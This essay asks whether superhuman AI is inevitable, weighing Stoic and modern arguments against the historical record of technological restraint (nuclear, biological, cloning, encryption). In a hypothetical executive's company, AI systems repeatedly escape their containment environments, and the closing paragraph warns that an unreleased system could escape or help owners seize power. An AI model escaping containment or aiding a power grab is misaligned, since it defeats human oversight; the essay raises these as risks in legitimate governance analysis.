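The doctor is a harder case than the other two because people sometimes recover without one, whereas nobody wrestles alone. Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, takes Chrysippus to mean, more broadly, that whatever actually brings about a recovery is fated along with it. On her reading, fate in the idle argument is a series of milestones in a person's life, whereas the Stoics meant the whole network of causes, including the person's own decisions.

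The argument goes wrong by treating a prediction that depends on someone's choice as if it held whatever they chose. Suppose a patient has a 90 percent chance of recovering if he calls a doctor and a 20 percent chance if he doesn't. His friends know that he always calls one, so they can correctly predict that he will probably recover. But if he hears the prediction, decides that he doesn't need a doctor and stays in bed, his chance falls to 20 percent.

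People are mistaken when they treat a forecast about AI as a reason not to act. Any such forecast already includes a guess about what legislators will do, so legislators who take it as proof that they can't change the outcome overlook the effect of their own choices.

But Chrysippus's reply doesn't refute everyone who calls AI inevitable. He accepted that some facts are "simple", such as that Socrates will die on a certain day whatever he does. Vinge, and later Barnett and colleagues, argued that one company's refusal would change little because its rivals would carry on. They didn't infer this merely from the claim that AI is coming. If they are right about the rivals, the arrival of superhuman AI is a simple fact for that company. It could still be a confatal one for a group of governments, because it would happen only if they allowed it, but we can't determine by logic which kind of fact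 it is.

The philosopher Carneades disagreed with Chrysippus. He argued that if every event follows from earlier causes, then our decisions do too, and nothing is in our power. Since some things plainly are in our power, he concluded that fate can't determine everything. Philosophers still disagree about this, but a treaty depends on the people who sign it even if earlier causes led them to sign it.

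Around AD 200, Alexander of Aphrodisias, a follower of Aristotle, offered a more practical version of the idle argument. He argued that if we can't tell whether Stoic determinism is true, it is safer not to believe it. If it is true and we reject it, we lose nothing, because we will do what we were always going to do, but if it is false and we accept it, we may neglect things we could and should have done. Hildebrandt thinks this version escapes Chrysippus's reply, as long as believing in determinism would make at least some ordinary people lazier. She notes that Alexander compares only the dangers of each belief, not the benefits. A Stoic could reply that accepting fate makes people happier.

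Alexander's argument depends on one of the two mistakes being harmless, which may not hold for AI. Someone who wrongly rejects universal fate loses nothing, because fate governs her efforts as well. But a government that wrongly thinks it can prevent superhuman AI might spend ten years on a ban that fails, when it could have spent them deciding who would control the technology and preparing hospitals and courts for its arrival.

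### From "eventually" to "now"

In *On Inevitability*, Fernando Borretti starts with a confusion about dates, in which people go from "machines will surpass us some day" to "so we should build them today". He also rejects the idea that history has a destination. He points out that the trends people cite as evidence that machines will replace humanity could equally lead to people enhancing themselves or uploading their minds, and these futures can't all come true.

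Most of Borretti's essay is about how belief in inevitability affects people's reasoning. He imagines an executive at an AI company who thinks that superintelligence is inevitable and close, so his company must build it first and build it well. Once the executive believes this, no safety record is bad enough to make him stop. If the company's systems keep escaping from the environments meant to contain them, he considers that unfortunate but thinks he has to work with the systems he has. A national security official starts from the same premise and concludes that the United States is in a race with China and has to win it.

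Safety researchers conclude that their job is to make the arrival of superhuman AI go well. Borretti says that a typical safety organisation announces on its website that superhuman AI is a few years away and that the organisation is working to make sure it goes right, without discussing whether anyone should build it. He thinks the belief that superintelligence is coming is supported by many researchers' expectation that it will be wonderful if it goes well. That expectation gives them little wish to stop it, and because they think it is coming anyway, they assume there must be some way for it to go well.

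Borretti's main example is unemployment. If AI took every job, governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone a basic income. Borretti asks why a state that no longer needed its citizens' work would go on paying them, especially if AI surveillance made revolt impossible. Researchers who take superintelligence for granted answer that we will need laws and institutions to keep the state in check. Borretti thinks that no law could do this for long and that the obvious answer is not to build the technology. He says people who have put inevitability at the centre of their beliefs don't notice this option.

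The confusion of dates explains less of this than Borretti suggests. His executive and his official both think superintelligence is coming soon, so they haven't confused "eventually" with "now". They are more likely mistaken about who could act. The executive can't prevent superhuman AI by closing his company, so he stops thinking about prevention. He may then tell legislators that prevention is impossible, although they have options he lacks.

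Borretti's other diagnosis is that setting a probability at 100 percent distorts thinking. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the belief is true / probability of the evidence if it is false).

Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that governments can't prevent superhuman AI, which is odds of 99 to 1. Two rival governments then agree to inspect each other's data centres, and such an agreement is twenty times as likely if prevention is possible as if it isn't. Her odds fall to about 5 to 1, or 83 percent. If she had started at 100 percent, no agreement would have lowered her confidence.

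In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, the technology researcher danah boyd (2024) recommends thinking about technology in probabilities for much the same reason. She is equally critical of people who say that any future is possible, because some futures are much more likely than others. She compares a new technology to chemotherapy. A good doctor recommends chemotherapy because of how it changes this patient's chances, without promising that it will work, and reconsiders as the results come in.

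Borretti concedes that for someone who really believes superintelligence is inevitable, it is probably rational to look for a narrow path to a good outcome. The safety researchers he criticizes may therefore be reasoning well from their premise, so his criticism is only as strong as his case that the premise is false.

Borretti also overgeneralises about safety researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the best-known organisations that warn about superintelligence, wants an international agreement to halt or strictly limit its development. Borretti's own claim that no institution could protect people who are economically useless is as absolute as the claims he attacks. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote and draw pensions. Their example doesn't prove him wrong, because they live in states that need other people's work, but it is a reason to put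 the chance of a solution above zero.

### Who is to blame for something that would have happened anyway

Drago's complaint is about responsibility. He coined the word "technocalvinism" for the belief that technology follows a course beyond human control, and that nobody is therefore to blame for helping it along. The name refers to the theologian John Calvin, who taught that God decides before people are born whom he will save and whom he will damn. Drago considers technocalvinism a stronger doctrine than technological determinism because it treats technology as the only force that matters.

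Drago is criticizing the essay in which Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation is coming whatever their company does. To show what is at stake, he quotes an earlier article in which Barnett guessed that wages had a one-in-three chance of falling below what people need to survive within twenty years, and a two-in-three chance within a hundred. The company has argued that most people could still live well on investments, government payments or charity, but Barnett had also warned that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

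In one respect, the label fits Barnett and colleagues badly, because they think full automation would be good and so don't need an excuse for bringing it about. It better fits someone who expects a technology to do great harm but builds it because others would build it anyway.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. If only consequences matter, George should take the job. Williams thought it also mattered what George himself would be doing, and many people agree. "Someone else would do it" is a reason to think that refusing will change little, but Drago thinks it doesn't excuse taking part, and he compares "the incentives made me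 do it" to "I was just following orders".

Drago is right to reject the step from "it was bound to happen" to "I am not to blame", but the Stoics show that people can hold the first belief without taking that step. Chrysippus compared a person to a cylinder on a slope. A push starts the cylinder moving, but it rolls because of its shape. In the same way, events prompt us to act, but our characters determine what we do. Hildebrandt quotes a report that Chrysippus had no patience with wrongdoers who took refuge in fate as if in a temple.

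He also finds it suspicious that believers in inevitability try to recruit people, as Barnett and colleagues did at the end of their essay. Marx called the workers' revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to bring it about, and Calvin preached to people whose fate he thought God had already settled. Drago says that anyone who truly believed a cause was inevitable would not need to work for it. The journalist Garrison Lovely likewise asks in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) why anyone would bother to convince others if AGI is inevitable.

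This is the idle argument again, and Chrysippus's reply answers it. Calvinists had a similar reply. According to the Westminster Confession of 1646, God had ordained the means of salvation as well as the people he would save, and Calvinists regarded preaching as one of those means. Marx wrote in the preface to *Capital* that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". Barnett and colleagues can similarly reply that if automation would bring medical cures, it makes sense to want it a year earlier even if it is certain to come.

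But if the engineers at one small company can bring full automation forward by enough to justify their careers, other people's decisions can presumably move the date too, and some of those people would like it to be later. Recruiting is consistent with believing that the outcome is certain, but it is much harder to reconcile with the claim that nobody's choices make any real difference.

boyd describes research by Lisa Messeri and Janet Vertesi on scientists and engineers at NASA, who treat the future they are planning as almost settled. These projected futures, which Messeri and Vertesi call "projectories", help large teams work together and keep going when funding is uncertain. Confident talk about AGI may likewise help recruit the staff and raise the money needed to build it. If so, AGI is less certain than the talk suggests, because building it depends partly on people believing the talk.

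### Who gains when people believe it

Other critics focus more on how the claim benefits the people who make it than on whether it is true. O'Sullivan's essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in Noema magazine in December 2025, describes "the manufacture of inevitability". In his account, AI companies say that AGI is between five and twenty years away, which is near enough to justify enormous investment but too far off for anyone to hold them to it. Investors put in money because AGI seems close, researchers move to where the money is, and other kinds of AI lose staff and funding. Governments delay regulation because they don't want to handicap their own companies. These changes make AGI more likely, which makes the original claim look like foresight.

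O'Sullivan thinks the vocabulary helps make the future seem fixed. The field's central problem, for example, came to be called "alignment", a term that presupposes both that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical rather than political. He also suggests that technology leaders who say nobody can stop progress mean that nobody can stop them.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly argues that promises about a vague and distant future keep attracting money because nobody can check them. Adding a date to claims of inevitability would partly solve this problem, because people could check a forecast for 2031 once that year had passed.

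Experts' estimates of when AGI will arrive have moved much closer in recent years, so O'Sullivan's account of AGI as a prediction that has kept receding since the middle of the twentieth century is out of date. But the cycle he describes would work just as well if executives were honest and progress were rapid.

Lovely also suspects that enthusiasts call superhuman AI inevitable to avoid arguing that it is desirable, because they would lose that argument with the public. He writes that on the few occasions when pollsters have asked Americans whether they want it, large majorities have said no.

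The Guardian essay also gives an example that counts against Barnett and colleagues' claim that invention follows quickly once the means exist. The computing power needed to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had existed for more than a decade before anyone used it for that purpose. According to the essay, people didn't know whether it was worth doing, and invention followed quickly only once they had decided what to try.

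Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, examines how two chief executives wrote about the future in autumn 2024. Sam Altman of OpenAI published *The Intelligence Age*, which is about a thousand words long, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long. Barkett finds the same four habits in both:

| Habit | Example |
|---|---|
| The writer distances himself from hype and then makes enormous predictions. | Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to predict that people will live twice as long. |
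| AGI appears as the next stage of history, rather than as the result of particular decisions. | Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages before the Intelligence Age, and sums up decades of disputed research as "deep learning worked". |
| The writer admits risks, but they don't change his conclusions. | Altman says the story will not be entirely positive, and that the benefits are too great to pass up. |
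| The future he describes needs companies like his, but he hardly mentions his company. | Amodei names Anthropic twice. |

Barkett is most convincing about the second habit. Altman writes of a "path" to the Intelligence Age, which suggests that the destination existed before anyone chose it. This leaves out the decisions to fund one kind of research and to build the data centres.

The third and fourth habits are harder to test, because almost any essay by a chief executive would show them. Barkett can say that admitting a risk makes the executive seem reasonable, that leaving out his company makes it seem indispensable, and that praising it is advertising. Both essays also contain phrases that fit Barkett's reading less well. Altman says the path is paved partly with "human will". Amodei writes that humanity was already heading towards democracy, but adds that this may be a statistical tendency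 rather than an inevitable outcome.

Barkett doesn't claim that either man's forecast is wrong, and acknowledges that the study has no evidence about how readers responded to the essays. The study therefore can't show that anyone gave up a choice after reading them, but Barkett's practical suggestion doesn't depend on showing this. Barkett wants public forums that would identify the decisions still open in AI development, and where companies would have to argue openly for their interests as their own.

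Older critics had an advantage because they could study the alternatives that people had rejected. The historian David Noble studied how American factories automated their machine tools after the Second World War. In one method, called record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded his movements, which it then repeated. In the other, numerical control, programmers wrote the instructions in an office. Numerical control won, and in *Forces of Production* (1984) Noble argued that managers favoured it largely because it took control of the work away from machinists, and that US Air Force money helped it succeed. The Air Force also had a technical reason, since it wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves that were very hard to cut by hand. Noble's history is therefore good evidence that power influenced the choice, but weaker evidence that power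 decided it.

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner showed that such choices can be made without anyone plotting them. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester that only large farms could afford. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Nobody had set out to ruin the smaller farms, but the research kept producing things that suited the biggest ones. Winner thought people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, before they have spent money and formed habits around it. If he was right, calling a technology inevitable does the most damage when the technology is new.

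Noble and Winner both wrote about the form a technology took and who gained from it. Their work strongly supports the claim that calling AI "inevitable" can hide choices about who controls it. It gives little support to the claim that people could choose not to build AI, since factories would probably have automated their machine tools in some form.

None of this shows that the forecast is false. An estate agent will say that house prices are going to rise whether or not he believes it, so his saying it is no evidence that they will rise or that they will fall. When a chief executive calls AGI inevitable, it is sensible to disregard his opinion and look at the chips, the rivals and the rate of progress. O'Sullivan says that the fundamental question is who benefits from the belief that AGI is coming, rather than whether it is coming. But a student choosing a career also needs to know whether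 it is.

People can also make the forecast and dislike what they foresee, as Butler did when he called for the destruction of every machine. Someone can believe that the public is right to oppose superhuman AI and still expect the public to lose, although Lovely says that people who call AGI inevitable really mean that the popular will shouldn't matter.

### The same charge against those who predict doom

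O'Sullivan also criticises people who warn that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. He argues that their warnings make AI companies look like reluctant guardians, the only ones responsible enough to handle what they are building, and draw attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their movements. He attributes the warnings' influence partly to money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded AI safety research and advice to governments.

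The reply about the estate agent applies here too. When a company gains from a warning, there is reason to look for evidence from someone else, but the danger may still be real. Some warnings also don't serve the companies, since the international halt MIRI wants would end their most valuable projects.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) extends the charge to almost everyone. It compares three manifestos and finds determinism in all of them: one by MIRI, one by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance as fast as possible, and one by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm AI does to marginalised groups. MIRI expects catastrophe, Andreessen expects abundance if governments stay out of the way, and DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities take control of it.

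Oldenburg and Papyshev call MIRI's position "explicitly fatalistic", but they also report that MIRI sees a narrow window in which governments could still act, which a fatalist would deny. DAIR isn't fatalistic either, since its members think organised resistance could change the result. They count a text as deterministic if it presents the future as fixed unless people take the action it recommends. This definition is too broad, because it would also make a determinist of a surgeon who says that a patient will die without an operation.

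A narrower version of their criticism is fair. The manifestos don't deny that there are options, but each hides some by presenting its own remedy as the only one that could work. A reader of MIRI's could conclude that the only choices are a global halt and extinction, without considering whether slower development or stricter control of the largest systems would be enough.

boyd thinks both enthusiasts and critics have incentives to sound certain. Venture capitalists and the US National Science Foundation like to hear that a technology will transform the world, while the critics' funders, and the editors who print their opinion pieces, like to hear that it will destroy something. On this view, confident predictions say as much about who pays for them as about AI.

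Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study by Bareis and Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive, but their plans for it differed with their countries' politics and economies. This is mild evidence against the strongest form of the objection, because governments that took AI's arrival for granted still made different choices about its form. However, the documents were about AI in general rather than superhuman AI.

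### Predicting a catastrophe in order to prevent it

Contrary to the critics, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy proposed in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002) that people should treat a future catastrophe as fated in order to prevent it, an approach he calls enlightened doomsaying. Dupuy thinks people often fail to act because they don't really believe in a disaster they know is likely, and rarely because they are ignorant of it. While the disaster remains one possibility among several, they find reasons to wait. He wants them to imagine that it has already happened and to look back from there at what they are doing now.

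To allow for this, he describes two ways of thinking about time. In the ordinary way, the past is fixed and the future branches. In the other, which he calls projected time, people treat the future as fixed and adjust their present actions to it. A company's staff do something similar when they all accept a five-year plan. The plan succeeds if their belief in it leads them to do what it requires.

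A prophecy of disaster has the opposite problem. If people believe it and act to prevent the disaster, the disaster doesn't happen and the prophecy turns out to be false. Dupuy recalls the biblical prophet Jonah, who announced that Nineveh would fall in forty days. The people repented, God spared the city, and Jonah was angry.

A little algebra makes the difficulty precise. Let b be the probability that people give to the catastrophe, and f(b) the probability that results once they have acted on that belief. A public forecast is accurate only if

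f(b) = b.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 90 percent if people see no danger, but only 5 percent if they are certain it will happen, because they then work hard to prevent it. If people believe a forecast that catastrophe is certain, their work makes the forecast false. If they respond in proportion to their worry, so that a believed probability b leads to a true probability f(b) = 0.9 − 0.85b, the only accurate forecast is about 49 percent. If they act only when they think catastrophe is more likely than not, no forecast is accurate, because any figure above 50 percent makes the true chance 5 percent and any other figure makes it 90 percent.

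Dupuy's solution relies on the example of nuclear deterrence. He thinks the threat of mutual destruction kept the peace during the Cold War because annihilation seemed like a fate that an accident could bring about at any time. Deterrence always had a small weight of failure, ε, which was enough to keep the catastrophe in everyone's picture of the future. Seeing it there made people careful enough to keep ε small. He insists that ε is not the chance of taking one branch rather than another, since projected time has no branches.

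This last claim is hard to make sense of, because if somebody prevents the catastrophe, it wasn't certain. Calling ε something other than a probability doesn't remove the contradiction. If ε is an ordinary small risk, the account of deterrence becomes coherent, because people who never forget a small danger may take enough care to keep it small. But then the catastrophe isn't fated, and Dupuy has only given a good argument for vigilance.

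His proposal is also coherent as an imaginative exercise. The psychologist Gary Klein recommends that teams hold a "premortem", in which they suppose that their project has failed and list the reasons. They don't have to believe that it will fail. A government could do the same for superhuman AI by supposing that it had lost control of the technology in 2032 and asking which decision from 2027 it would most want to change.

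A conditional warning avoids the paradox. "The chance is 90 percent if we carry on and 5 percent if we act" stays true whatever people do, and it gives them a reason to act. Dupuy would object that people have heard many such warnings, such as those about the climate, and have done too little. He may be right, but this is a claim about what motivates people, and a prophecy of certain doom could just as easily persuade them to give up.

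## Have societies ever given up a technology that offered a large advantage?

Anyone who thinks people could decline to build superhuman AI should be able to name other tempting technologies that people have declined. Researchers have collected well over a hundred candidates. Some were not very tempting, and people only delayed others or left them to another country. But a few are hard to explain if societies always adopt whatever makes them richer or stronger.

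### Three attempts to collect the cases

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, looked for technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many had seemed inevitable at the time. He described the resulting collection, the largest of its kind, in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) and in a lightly edited version, *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*. He has said that it includes about 160 candidates and that many of them need much more investigation.

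Societies have passed up technologies for very different reasons. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, known as "death dust", even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. In England, investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Fear of the technology explains only some of these decisions. Others resulted from cost, a feud between government departments or a mistake.

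Maas concludes that states have held back more often than their interests would suggest, and more often than people expected at the time. He thinks this should make us slightly more optimistic about restraint in future, but he doesn't argue that restraint on AI would be easy or wise.

Several of his examples are weaker than they look. He suggests that American drivers gave up electric cars because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but petrol cars could also go much further without stopping. He lists an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The United States launched the needles in 1963 and only gave up on launching more. He also includes a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, but the shoguns only restricted guns, and farmers kept many to protect their crops.

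AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, used a stricter definition. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers only cases in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would not directly affect them. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading related work. Jeffrey Heninger then investigated three of them, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough figures for what people gave up:

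- Nuclear power would have been worth between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, along with thousands of lives, to the countries that restricted it.
- Geoengineering, such as cooling the planet by scattering particles in the upper atmosphere, could be worth between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
- In a challenge trial, researchers test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers. Doing this early for covid could have saved between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

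AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by a colleague of Heninger's, draws lessons from the three cases. Scientists have the most influence while a field is small. Research on geoengineering was nearly taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke the silence, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Regulators can also resist enormous economic pressure, because people blame them when something they approved goes wrong but give them little credit when it goes well.

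Stopping people from using a technology also stops it from getting cheaper. If a technology's costs would have fallen as fast as those of solar panels, missing five doublings of output leaves it costing about three times as much as it otherwise would. Nuclear power looks easy to do without partly because many countries stopped building reactors, which kept it from getting cheaper.

AI Impacts is very unsure whether any particular person or company could have profited from the technologies in its cases. An earlier covid vaccine would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from it. In that case, the company would have had little financial incentive to release it sooner.

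In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) gives a less systematic list of technologies that she guesses are valuable and that people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics. For instance, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. She adds that progress is often slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

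Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. The penicillin example supports her, though it shows people overlooking a technology rather than refusing one they wanted. She also criticises a habit of treating every pressure as infinitely strong, so that a temporary delay counts as no delay.

### Eight cases compared

None of these lists records how easily anyone could have caught a cheat, which matters whenever one country's restraint depends on another's.

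| Technology | Advantage offered | Substitutes | Detecting violations | How long restraint lasted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Overwhelming force, and safety from invasion | A nuclear-armed ally | Fairly easy, because plants are large and tests shake the ground | Since 1970 for most countries | Nine countries have them |
| Biological weapons | Cheap mass killing | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Hard, because the same equipment makes vaccines | Since 1975 for most countries | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
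| Human reproductive cloning | A genetic copy of a chosen person | Fertility treatment, for most parents | Hard in the laboratory, easy once there is a child to test | Since 1997 | No confirmed cloned baby |
| Recombinant DNA | New medicines and basic knowledge | Few | Hard, except through publications | Under a year for the full pause | Work resumed under safety rules |
| Supersonic airliners | Half the flying time | Ordinary jets | Very easy | American ban on flights over land from 1973; in 2025 President Trump ordered its repeal | Concorde retired in 2003 and has no successor in service |
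| Blinding lasers | Disabling enemy soldiers | Guns, and lasers that only dazzle | Moderate, because victims have distinctive injuries | Since 1995 | No army openly fields them |
| Genetically modified crops in Europe | Less spraying and often higher yields | Ordinary crops, and imported modified feed | Easy with a genetic test | Since the late 1990s | Farmers grow one type of maize, mostly in Spain |
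| Strong encryption | Private messages and secure trade | Weak encryption | Very hard, because anyone can copy software | Export limits mostly ended in 2000 | Spread worldwide |

Restraint has lasted best where cheating is easy to see. But supersonic airliners and modified crops also have good substitutes, so we can't tell from these cases whether easy detection or the substitutes mattered more.

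Recombinant DNA is the case scientists most often cite as a model. In 1974 biologists who had learned to splice genes from one organism into another asked their colleagues to stop some of these experiments until they understood the dangers. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions. ORF Middle East credits the meeting with influencing the rules of the US National Institutes of Health and the biosafety levels that laboratories use worldwide. By 1982 diabetics could buy insulin made by modified bacteria. Asilomar is good evidence that a small profession can pause its own research, but it is little evidence about whether societies can give up a technology, because hardly anyone at the meeting wanted to give this one up.

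### Sweden decides against the bomb

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that fifteen, twenty or twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Sixty years later, nine countries had them. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered. Ten countries have built their own bombs, including South Africa, which later dismantled them. So between 68 and 74 percent of the programmes did not produce a bomb.

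Sweden was among the countries that came closest to building nuclear weapons without doing so. It was neutral, it faced the Soviet Union across the Baltic, and no treaty obliged anyone to defend it. Its military began to study the bomb in 1945. The government then backed reactors that ran on natural uranium, which Sweden had in its own shale. These reactors could also produce plutonium for weapons. In 1954 the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for a Swedish bomb. A poll in 1957 found more Swedes in favour than against, and the prime minister, Tage Erlander, was at first inclined to agree.

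Many of the women in Erlander's Social Democratic Party strongly opposed building nuclear weapons, and the issue threatened to split the party. Around the end of the 1950s he settled on a compromise. Sweden would put off the decision, and in the meantime scientists could study nuclear weapons only to learn how to protect the country from them. The scientists interpreted this limit broadly and learned a good deal about how to build a bomb.

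While the politicians waited, the military case for a bomb weakened. Officers realised that it would use up money they wanted for aircraft, and strategists began to argue that a small arsenal would attract a Soviet attack rather than prevent one. Swedish leaders also expected the United States to help them in a war, even though their public position was neutrality. By the mid-1960s few officers were still pressing for the bomb, and in 1968 Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

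In 1958, opponents of Swedish nuclear weapons only had to postpone the decision until their side was stronger. Delay was easier than it would be with AI, because no Swedish company was losing customers while the government decided.

### The Soviet Union signs a ban and breaks it

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. In 1972 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and stockpiling such weapons. It came into force in 1975 and still has no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

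The Soviet government used the ban to hide a biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian drug-making organisation, which worked on plague, smallpox and anthrax. Biopreparat and the military laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible.

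The Soviet Union hid one of the largest weapons programmes in the world for most of two decades. Foreign governments did not learn how large it was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

Part of the reason was mistrust. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said after he moved to the United States that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, the Soviet Union could not distinguish real American restraint from well-hidden cheating.

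The ban partly worked. The United States and Britain kept to it, and there is no sign that the Soviet Union gained any military advantage from breaking it. But if the treaty had covered a technology that could secretly change the balance of power, the other members would have found out about the violation far too late.

### Whether substitutes explain the record

Barnett and colleagues argue that people forgo a technology only if it has good substitutes or its benefits come slowly, which fits much of the table. Without supersonic flights, passengers can still reach New York the same day on slower planes, and a country that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for the clones to grow up.

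The availability of a substitute explains the two detailed cases less well. The Soviet Union kept its anthrax even though it had thousands of nuclear warheads, which were about as good a substitute as a government could want. Sweden gave up pursuing nuclear weapons, which had no technical equal, even though it faced a much stronger neighbour that had them.

Barnett and colleagues could reasonably answer that Sweden did have a substitute, the prospect of American help, but this answer changes the theory. Physics determines whether coal can replace uranium in a power station, but if a promise of protection counts as a substitute, governments can create substitutes by negotiating. A country might then give up superhuman AI in return for a share of the benefits or a guarantee against attack. The theory would describe what an agreement must offer to succeed, rather than prove that no agreement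 could.

In the failures that Barnett and colleagues cite, governments were trying to control a technology, not give it up. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries but used presses themselves, and Protestantism spread anyway. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century to keep its monopoly on the machines, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The Ottoman Empire lasted a long time while largely going without printing. Its Muslims printed almost nothing in Turkish until the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg, though historians dispute whether the sultans ever formally banned printing.

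Encryption is similar. In the 1990s the United States generally let companies export encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke such a key in eight days using computers at his institute and elsewhere. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possibilities, so customers abroad had good reason to buy stronger products from other suppliers. They could also get strong encryption for free, because Phil Zimmermann had released a program in 1991 and copies soon reached other countries. The government investigated him for three years but never charged him. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the export limits.

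That failure of control matters for AI because people can copy a trained model as easily as an encryption program. But American banks and spies used strong encryption throughout, so the case shows how hard it is to keep a useful technology from others. It doesn't show what happens when everyone who could have a technology agrees to do without it.

The Baruch Plan was the nearest attempt at that. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear work, after which the Americans would destroy their bombs. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was running, and tested its own bomb in 1949. This is probably the best single case for the determinists, because two rivals had a serious proposal for giving up a decisive weapon and it failed within months.

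### What would count as a counterexample

A technology would refute Barnett and colleagues only if it met all their criteria and everyone who knew how to build it chose not to for a long time.

Geoengineering is the closest example. AI Impacts estimates that it would cost only $1 billion to $10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the possible benefit. It would work within months or years, and nothing else could cool the planet as quickly. Many governments could afford it, yet none has done it. Warming has not yet done very much damage, though, so the temptation may still grow. A country that cooled the planet would also cool it for its rivals, so it would gain no lead over them. Barnett and colleagues specify advantages "to those who adopt it", so they can fairly exclude this case. AI is different because a company can charge for it and an army can keep it to itself.

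Since there is no clear counterexample, the obvious test is to count how often societies have given up technologies that offered a large advantage. For a fair count, people would need to rate the size, speed and uniqueness of the advantage each technology on a long list offered, without knowing what happened to it, and only then check which ones societies gave up. Nobody has done this, and critics could call the ratings circular if the raters already knew the outcomes.

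Even a perfect count might show little, because so few technologies qualify. Suppose five meet all the criteria and restraint failed in every case. If restraint fails 70 percent of the time, five failures in a row would still happen about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). It would take nine in a row to bring that probability below one in twenty. The record could therefore show that restraint on very powerful technologies usually fails, but it is too short to show that restraint always fails. No period of restraint could refute the claim that restraint will eventually fail, unless the claim includes a date.

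### What the record leaves out

Abandoned technologies leave few traces. Maas points out that historians write about the weapons that countries built and the treaties that failed, but rarely mention proposals that committees quietly rejected. When people do find such a proposal, they often assume it would never have worked, although the committee may have rejected it because it was dangerous. Both habits make restraint look rarer than it was.

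The way researchers collect cases makes restraint look more common than it is. Maas, AI Impacts and Grace all looked for examples of restraint, and people who brainstorm examples of something will find them. Nobody knows how many tempting technologies there have been. If there were 200, Maas's 160 candidates would be strong evidence against determinism, even after removing the weak ones. If there were 20,000, restraint would be rare. The collections show that restraint happens and some of the reasons for it, but not how often it happens.

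A few decades of restraint are also weak evidence that it will last. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997. If there had been a 10 percent chance each year since then that someone would produce a cloned baby, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance that nobody had done it by now. Japan's restrictions on guns lasted much longer, but they depended on having no foreign enemy nearby. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed within a generation.

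Most of the successes also limited use rather than invention. No country has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but thousands are ready to launch. European farmers grow very little genetically modified maize, but European cattle eat imported genetically modified soya. With superhuman AI, limiting use might not be enough, because a system never released to the public could still escape or help its owners seize power.

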